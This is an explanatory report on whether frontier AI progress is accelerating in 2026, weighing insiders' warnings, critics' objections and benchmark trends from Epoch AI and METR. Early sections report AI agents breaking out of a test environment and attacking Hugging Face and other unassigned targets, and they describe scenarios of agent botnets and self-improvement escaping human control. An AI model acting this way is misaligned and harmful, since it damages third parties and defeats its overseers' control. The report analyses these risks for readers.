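# Is frontier AI progress accelerating toward a riskier phase, or is that hype?

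## What exactly is the claim, and what do sceptics deny?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude. Few people dispute that these models have improved fast. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. The argument that broke out in September 2026 was about the narrower questions of whether the improvement is speeding up, whether AI is now causing the speed-up, and whether a more dangerous period is coming or the idea is just a story that benefits the people telling it.

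### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings had been building since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models about a week later. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

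On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned, meaning reliably in line with what its makers intend.

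Amodei's own essay followed on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, chiefly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm, no better aligned but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then among governments worldwide, but he did not ask anyone to halt training.

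Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both agreed within hours. In a longer follow-up statement, described by Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman named two catastrophes to avoid: people losing control of the future to AI, and one person, company or country using AI to dominate everyone else. Both chief executives went further at the end of November, when Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

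Two days after Coxon's posts, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejected the extinction scenario in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. President Trump responded by playing down the need for his administration to check AI development, and several commentators called the whole episode a sales pitch. These critics do not all deny the same thing. Knowing how a frontier model is developed makes it easier to see what each of them denies.

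### How a frontier model is made

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but little skill at carrying a task through to the end.

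A model gains more of that skill through reinforcement learning (RL). It attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. RL works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check an answer or run the code. A reasoning model is one that has learned, largely through RL, to work through a problem at length before answering. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a computer. It can open files, run programs, read the results and try again.

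All of this takes compute, the field's word for calculation and the chips that perform it. More compute generally produces a better model. Better data also help, as do better algorithms, which get more ability from the same number of chips. People used to do all the research needed to find those algorithms. Now AI agents write much of the code and run some of the experiments, which is how AI can contribute to its own progress.

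Developers and outside testers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the public doesn't see every model in use. Veiga (2026) noted in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was still in internal testing at OpenAI. Altman wrote that older safety frameworks dealt mainly with the release of finished models, but that OpenAI now prepares a written safety case before any RL run that it expects to raise a frontier model's abilities substantially.

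### Four claims in one

The warning that AI is accelerating into a riskier phase bundles together four claims:

1. The rate claim: capabilities are improving at a rising rate.
2. The cause claim: AI's own research work is a main cause of the rise.
3. The loop claim: the process will sustain itself, because each generation of models speeds up work on the next.
4. The danger claim: graver danger will follow soon.

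Not everyone who gave the warnings made all four claims. Amodei stated the rate and cause claims outright and gave a rough date for the change. He was more careful about the loop, saying that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" and could outrun human control if left unchecked. Coxon, at least in the widely quoted posts, said that progress "is not slowing", a weaker claim than saying it has sped up.

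Some of the four claims could be true and others false. AI could do a large share of research without progress accelerating, if new ideas were getting harder to find at the same time. Danger could grow even if progress stayed steady, since steady progress can still take AI past dangerous capability thresholds. For similar reasons, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) suspects in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that safety debates pay too much attention to the loop.

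### Who denies what

Critics of the measurements dispute the claim about the rate of progress, or think nobody can justify it yet. Scores can rise because developers train on material that resembles the test, and a test may have little to do with useful work. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that a laboratory can easily mistake gains in a researcher's output for real scientific progress, because the gains are obvious at once while the progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

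A sceptic may fully accept that progress has accelerated but attribute the extra speed to ordinary causes, such as bigger data centres, more money and staff, or a new training method whose easy gains will run out. This dispute over causes is hard to settle because the laboratories increased both their spending and their use of AI agents over the same period. Narayanan distinguishes between delegating a task to AI, automating it fully, and automating a whole process. He argues that none of these amounts to faster progress, let alone to recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. His precedent is software engineering. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off.

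Those who expect bottlenecks dispute the loop claim. In Gao's analogy, a nuclear chain reaction runs away only if each split atom goes on to split more than one other on average; below that, it dies out. Similarly, AI can speed up research for a while without setting off a runaway process if each round of improvement makes the next round harder by more than it helps. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, said in ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) that the main limits on the models are compute and high-quality data. Peter Slattery of MIT, who takes the catastrophic scenario seriously, told the same reporter that it was very uncertain whether the feedback loop is feasible. Narayanan thinks the bottleneck is people. He expects AI to take over whatever can be specified as a task, while humans keep the work in between, which is hard to formalise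 but still essential.

Part of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Ioan Marc Jones (2026) wrote in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that there is no evidence of it at all. Jones has a case if the term means AI building its successor with no human involvement. Narayanan pointed out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's own chart still stood at 0%. Amodei uses the term more loosely to mean AI doing a growing share of the work under human direction, and there is plenty of evidence of that. The loop claim requires more automation than Amodei's definition but less than Jones's. A few people in the loop would not prevent a runaway process unless they also slowed it down.

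Believers in slow diffusion accept that models may improve quickly in the laboratory but deny that the world will change at the same speed. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use. The best-known statement of the wider outlook is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean trivial. It contrasts with pictures of AI as something like a separate species. The diffusion argument is strong as a forecast about jobs or economic growth, because firms have to reorganise before they gain much. It is weaker against the danger claim. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break in, and if organisations are slow to take up new technology, they will be slow to take up new defences as well.

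The danger claim also faces a philosophical objection. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a language model is a fixed function that has no more goals than a thermostat. He says researchers call regular behaviour a "goal" for convenience, then treat that goal as a real inner cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is a fair criticism of loose language, but it weakens Amodei's botnet scenario less, because that scenario requires only that agents behave in a certain way, whatever we call the cause.

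The remaining critics question the motives behind the warnings. Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Saying that a machine could kill everyone, for example, makes it sound worth any investment. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. The charge of self-interest fits some of those who spoke up better than others. Coxon, for instance, left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). More importantly, the charge contradicts none of the four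 claims, because a self-serving warning can still be true. It is, however, a reason to give less weight to a chief executive's word and more to measurements that outsiders can make or check.

Some commentators combine these positions. Das doubts that models will improve themselves out of human control, but sees a real risk that they will help someone build a biological weapon. Marcus believes that the insiders are sincere, that AI is already doing harm and that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but he denies that any of this implies extinction by 2030. Narayanan thinks that Anthropic's figures show nothing close to an intelligence explosion, but also that regulating a fully closed loop would be better than limiting compute. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, found early signs of some of the relevant abilities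 in current systems, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. According to Veiga, it called the likelihood and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous".

### Fast is not the same as accelerating

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. If time horizons start at one hour and double every year, the yearly gains are one, two, four and then eight hours, so the curve bends upwards on an ordinary chart and progress seems to be accelerating. On a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height, the same numbers form a straight line because the doubling rate is constant.

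The table sets that steady case beside three others, in hours.

| Year | Steady doubling | One-off jump | Trend break | Ever-rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |

In the one-off jump, the second year brings two doublings instead of one, and then the old pace returns. A new training method with limited gains would look like this. In the trend break, the pace rises to two doublings a year and stays there, so the line on the logarithmic chart is straight again but steeper. In the last column, each year brings one more doubling than the year before, which is roughly what the loop claim predicts.

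From here on, acceleration means a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale. For quantities that grow by multiplying, such as time horizons or compute, the scale is logarithmic, so acceleration means a shorter doubling time. For index scores, it means more points per year. Fast growth with a constant doubling time does not count, however large the yearly gains become.

Danger depends on the level a model has reached as well as on how fast models are improving. If the ability to complete 16-hour tasks were enough for a serious cyberattack, models would reach it in year 4 with steady doubling and in year 3 with a one-off jump. Defenders would have a year less to prepare even if the jump had entirely ordinary causes.

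In year 2, the last three columns are all 8. At that point, observers could not tell from measurements of the time horizon alone whether they were seeing a passing jump, a lasting break or the start of a runaway process. Amodei dated the speed-up to roughly the summer of 2026, so observers had about half a year of data by December.

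## Are benchmark scores rising faster than before?

Most benchmarks reach saturation within a few years, meaning the best models all score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Measuring progress over a longer period therefore requires combining many tests, which two organisations have done in different ways. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, works out how long a model's tasks would take a skilled person.

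### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average of scores would mislead, because different models take different tests and 60% on a hard test can be worth more than 90% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. The statistics resemble those that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

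σ(*a*<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>j</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, using a model's score in place of the probability.

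Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, while model B has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. If *a* is 1 for both tests, A's scores imply that the hard test is about 3.6 units more difficult than the easy one. B's score implies that its ability equals the hard test's difficulty, so B should get about 97% on the easy test. A computer estimates all the models' abilities and all the benchmarks' difficulties together by looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. Old tests remain useful after saturation because they help place old and new models on the same scale.

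The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

### The change of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8.3 points a year before then and about 15.5 points a year afterwards.

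The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its date. Epoch's 90% intervals for the yearly gain are 6 to 11 points before the break and 13 to 18 after it, so they do not overlap. The break itself could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines will always fit better than one, so Epoch also applied two standard penalties for the extra complexity. When it resampled the data, the two-line model still scored better about 90% of the time under one penalty and 80% under the other. Epoch did not test the two-line model against a smooth upward curve.

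By September 2026 Epoch AI had more data and split the models into two groups. The record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024. Among other models, it had risen by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In September 2024 the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. So the arrival of reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in scores and faster growth. That probably explains why the first analysis put the change in trend as early as April. It fitted two lines that had to meet, so the steeper line had to start before the jump to account for it.

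Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so it is comparing two periods as much as two kinds of model.

After the jump, reasoning models' scores follow a straight line. Claude Fable 5, which set the record on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5, close to the fitted line's value of 162.0 for that day. For 21 months, the best public models improved more than twice as fast as their predecessors had, but at a steady pace. If AI was speeding up AI research during that time, either the effect was too small to show in these scores or something else was slowing progress by a similar amount.

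### Were the November 2026 models above the line?

Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A few days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for the lead on the index, but that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

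Epoch's September trend line gives a score of about 168 for 9 November, the day Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 scored 6 points higher, a level the trend would have reached roughly five months later. Epoch also calculated a range that should contain nine in ten new record-holders if the trend holds. For that date, the range was about 164.4 to 173.9, so Fable 5.2 is at the top edge. If the old trend still held, a new record-holder would score this high about one time in twenty.

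That makes a new acceleration plausible, but one score at the edge of a range is weak evidence. Epoch re-estimates the whole index as results come in, which alone can move a score by about a point. Between its two analyses, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2's rose from 152.0 to 153.3. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar score strengthens the case for acceleration because a different company built that model, but the same benchmarks could be overstating both models' abilities.

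It is tempting to draw a line from an earlier record to the new one and read off the slope. The answer depends heavily on where the line starts:

| Starting model | Date | ECI | Points per year from there to Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 22 |
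| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 27 |

Much of the steady rise in the last column comes from how the rates are calculated. Every row ends at the same unusually high score, and its 6 extra points add more to a rate measured over five months than to one measured over two years.

In Epoch's September data, no public model beat Fable 5 after June, so by the end of August the record was about two and a half points below the trend line. The record then rose to 169 and later 174, so part of the autumn rise was catching up. Amodei dated the speed-up to roughly the summer, when the public record did not change. Both could be true if the laboratories were already using stronger models internally, but the public scores cannot show that.

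### How METR measures a time horizon

An index point means little to anyone outside the field. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.
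2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of them as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an estimate.
3. It connects the model to software that lets it use tools, then has it attempt every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
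4. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. METR reports an 80% horizon as well.

In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein discussed what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The hours measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model can work alone. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

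The human times also come from professionals who had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task here is one that a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

### From a seven-month doubling to 105 days

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about seven months, using models released since 2019. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated shorter doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, and judged progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster.

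In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). In later estimates, the time horizon doubled about every 105 days for models released since 2024.

To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, divide 365 by the number of days and raise 2 to that power.

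| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of March 2025 | 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 2024, as of August 2025 | 185 days | 2.0 | 3.9 times |
| 2025, as of August 2025 | 135 days | 2.7 | 6.5 times |
| Models since 2024, later estimate | 105 days | 3.5 | 11 times |

The doubling time has halved, so this counts as acceleration. In two years, a one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours at the old pace and to about 124 hours, or three working weeks, at the new pace.

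The finding holds even if the human task times are quite uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

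However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress up to 2024 look faster than it was, but it cannot explain the fast doubling since then, because OpenAI's o1 had already passed 30 minutes in December 2024.

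In 2026 the measure had a different problem, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the leading models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Opus 4.5 then led at about 5 hours. Two and a half months after its release, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, half of Cotra's figure, with ten months of the year left. Taken at face value, the horizon had doubled in two months. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase over Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable.

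### Does the speed-up appear on other measures?

The ECI and the time horizon might share some quirk, so in April 2026 Epoch ran the same test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index described earlier, and a measure from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code.

For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each one predicted the next six months. It then added one more result to the data and repeated the test. This is harder than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit old results closely and still forecast badly. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

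Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best forecasts overall came from fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it was unclear from the data whether the pace had risen once or was still rising.

WeirdML was the exception: a single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and labs have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that kind of work. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to reveal a break.

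If Epoch's suggestion is right, the acceleration is real but doesn't extend to AI capabilities in general. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. These skills also matter most for AI research, so an acceleration confined to them could still support the claim that AI is speeding up its own development.

### METR's update of November 2026

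METR returned to the problem on 20 November with longer tasks and some that require judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research, using time horizons and METR's own capability index, the MCI. According to the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

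Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review story, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, meaning with a constant doubling time. By this account, METR's update continues the fast trend that began in 2024 rather than breaking from it.

The models did much worse on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Models could still be improving quickly at such work, but it will take repeated tests to find out, because these results cover only one point in time.

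### Was Mythos a jump or the start of a steeper line?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model scored well above the company's earlier trend on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic tried two dates for a possible break in the trend. Progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. Moving the break by one release more than doubles the new slope, which means there are too few points after the break to measure a slope.

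Public data make the jump look smaller. Mythos Preview does not appear in Epoch's September table, and METR could not measure it reliably. The nearest public substitute is Fable 5, released in June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Fable 5's score was almost exactly on Epoch's line.

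Fable 5 was a large gain for Anthropic but did not change the industry's trend, because much of that gain brought Anthropic level with OpenAI. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, scored 157.7, nearly 4 points below the industry trend line, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 in April.

The delay before release also hides some of the lead over the trend. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5 in April, it was 3 points above the trend line then, or about two and a half months ahead. That is still well within the range Epoch would expect from the old trend.

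So Mythos on its own looks more like a modest one-off jump. The evidence for a steeper trend comes from the autumn models, and later scores are needed to confirm or refute it. If Fable 5.2 just scored high by chance and the old trend still holds, the record should stall until the trend line catches up, as it did last summer. If the autumn brought a real but one-off jump, new records should rise by 14 points a year from the higher level. If the trend has steepened, new records should move increasingly far above the old trend line. The table shows the expected records in each case, assuming 28 points a year, double the old rate, for the last one.

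| Best public ECI score | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Old line, with Fable 5.2 an outlier | 175 | 182 |
| One-off jump, then the old rate | 181 | 188 |
| Steeper line | 188 | 202 |

A single model's score is typically uncertain by about 3 points either way, so one release in May may not be enough to distinguish 181 from 188. Several releases from different companies probably would be, and by November the gap would be clear. A continued rise at only one company would be weaker evidence, since Mythos showed how easily catching up can be mistaken for acceleration. Knowing how much training compute each model used would also help, because a jump that came from one unusually large training run might not happen again.

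Evidence from unreleased models could show sooner whether progress is accelerating. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to evidence from inside the company, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment's central estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Even 1.3 times would be an acceleration, and it would have begun while the public index was still following a straight line.

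## How far can benchmark trends be trusted?

The evidence for acceleration so far comes from lines on charts. A line can bend because models are improving faster, but also because of how people designed the tests or turned the results into a single number.

### Are index points equal steps of ability?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way temperature does, where a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same change as a rise from 30 to 40. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show how much better. If Lewis is right, nobody can say whether models gained more ability this year than last year, and a claim of acceleration requires that comparison.

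A made-up index shows the problem.

| Year | Best score, original scale | Best score, restretched scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 106 |
| 2 | 112 | 112 |
| 3 | 126 | 118 |
| 4 | 140 | 124 |

On the original scale, progress rises from 6 to 14 points a year in year 2. The restretched scale leaves scores up to 112 unchanged and shrinks each point above that to three-sevenths of its size, so progress stays at 6 points a year. The models keep the same order, and the new scale can predict exactly the same test results if the statistician also restretches the benchmarks' difficulties and adjusts the curves that link ability to score.

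Epoch prefers its own scale because of the shape of those curves. The ECI formula gives every benchmark the same symmetrical S-shaped curve, varying only its position and steepness. On the restretched scale, a benchmark with a difficulty near 112 would need a lopsided curve. The spacing of ECI points therefore depends on an assumption about the curves' shape, and Lewis says real benchmarks fit that assumption only approximately.

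The best reply to the objection that the bend in the trend comes from how the scale is stretched is that the scale would need a kink at exactly that point, which would be a strange coincidence unless something explained it. Better evidence would be two groups of models that crossed the same range of scores at different speeds, because no restretching could hide that difference. Epoch's data don't quite provide this, because the scores of the slow and fast groups barely overlap. On its September trend lines, the older kind of model had reached roughly 136 by the time of GPT-4.5, while reasoning models started at roughly 138.

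METR measures time horizons in hours of human work, which aren't equal steps of ability either. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that gain is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it is 1.3 doublings. Lewis finds doublings more natural because the time people need for a task grows exponentially as it gets harder for them. Doublings aren't perfectly even, though. Fithian found that the ones just below 30 minutes were comparatively easy.

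Some forecasts don't depend on how task length relates to underlying ability. To estimate when models will manage a 16-hour job, we need only the dates at which they passed each shorter length, and a shorter doubling time makes the estimated date earlier.

### Do the tests favour the models they measure?

Lewis suggests that new benchmarks explain a kink in the trend in 2024. Around then, researchers published many benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks distinguish strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones.

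METR's task suite is similarly divided. Roughly the easiest quarter consists of very simple software actions, and most of the rest consists of full tasks with many steps. Small differences in reliability grow over a long task. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95% to 98% raises its chance of completing 20 steps in a row from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement could therefore raise the total score slowly while models are mastering the simple actions and quickly once they reach the full tasks, which is about when METR's trend steepened.

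If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024 because they share an error, so they should count as one piece of evidence instead of two. WeirdML used one kind of problem throughout and showed no bend, which fits this account. But Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, and it can't explain why the estimated doubling time fell again in 2025, from 185 days to 135, since models had already moved on to the full tasks by then. It would explain the high index scores of November 2026 only if the mix of benchmarks had changed again.

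Laboratories can also train their models for the benchmark, on purpose or by accident. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A laboratory that happened to train a model on a few of those topics could raise the model's time horizon considerably.

In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry looked for signs that public tasks inflate models' time horizons. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always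 completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move the result.

Keeping tasks private stops a model from learning the answers, but it can still practise on similar work. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the time-horizon paper, explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), that any task a computer can grade can also become a training exercise. To avoid overstating real-world performance, he says, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the laboratories use in training, and the laboratories have far more money to spend on building them.

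Practising for a benchmark does make a model better at the tasks it tests, but the higher score shouldn't be read as a gain in general ability. Practice inflates scores, but it affects the slope of the trend only if the amount of practice changes. A laboratory that trains harder for the tests each year makes progress look faster than it is.

A benchmark can become less useful over time. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, long a standard programming benchmark, no longer measured progress at the frontier, partly because of contamination (test material had got into training data). Baker (2026) describes the announcement in *Passing tests are not enough*. Flaws in the tests can also hold scores down. OpenAI found that some tests reject correct fixes because a programmer wrote them to check one particular fix. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10% of the benchmark's tasks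 were faulty.

### What does saturation show about speed?

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is the hardest part. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

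ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

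Models went from failing almost everything to solving almost everything on Tier 4 in 14 months, and covered most of that range on ARC-AGI-3 in eight. That is very fast progress, but a single test cannot easily show acceleration, because scores follow an S-shaped curve even when ability rises steadily. Suppose ability grew at a constant rate and took the score from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Under the ECI's formula, the score would rise 31 points in the first five months, 50 in the next five and 12 in the last four. An observer might conclude that progress had sped up and then slowed down, although ability grew at the same rate throughout.

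If each new benchmark covers a similar range of difficulty and remains challenging for half as long as the one before, progress is probably speeding up. But designers rarely make their benchmarks comparable in this way. They usually aim at what the next models might be able to do, so how long a benchmark lasts also depends on how well they guessed.

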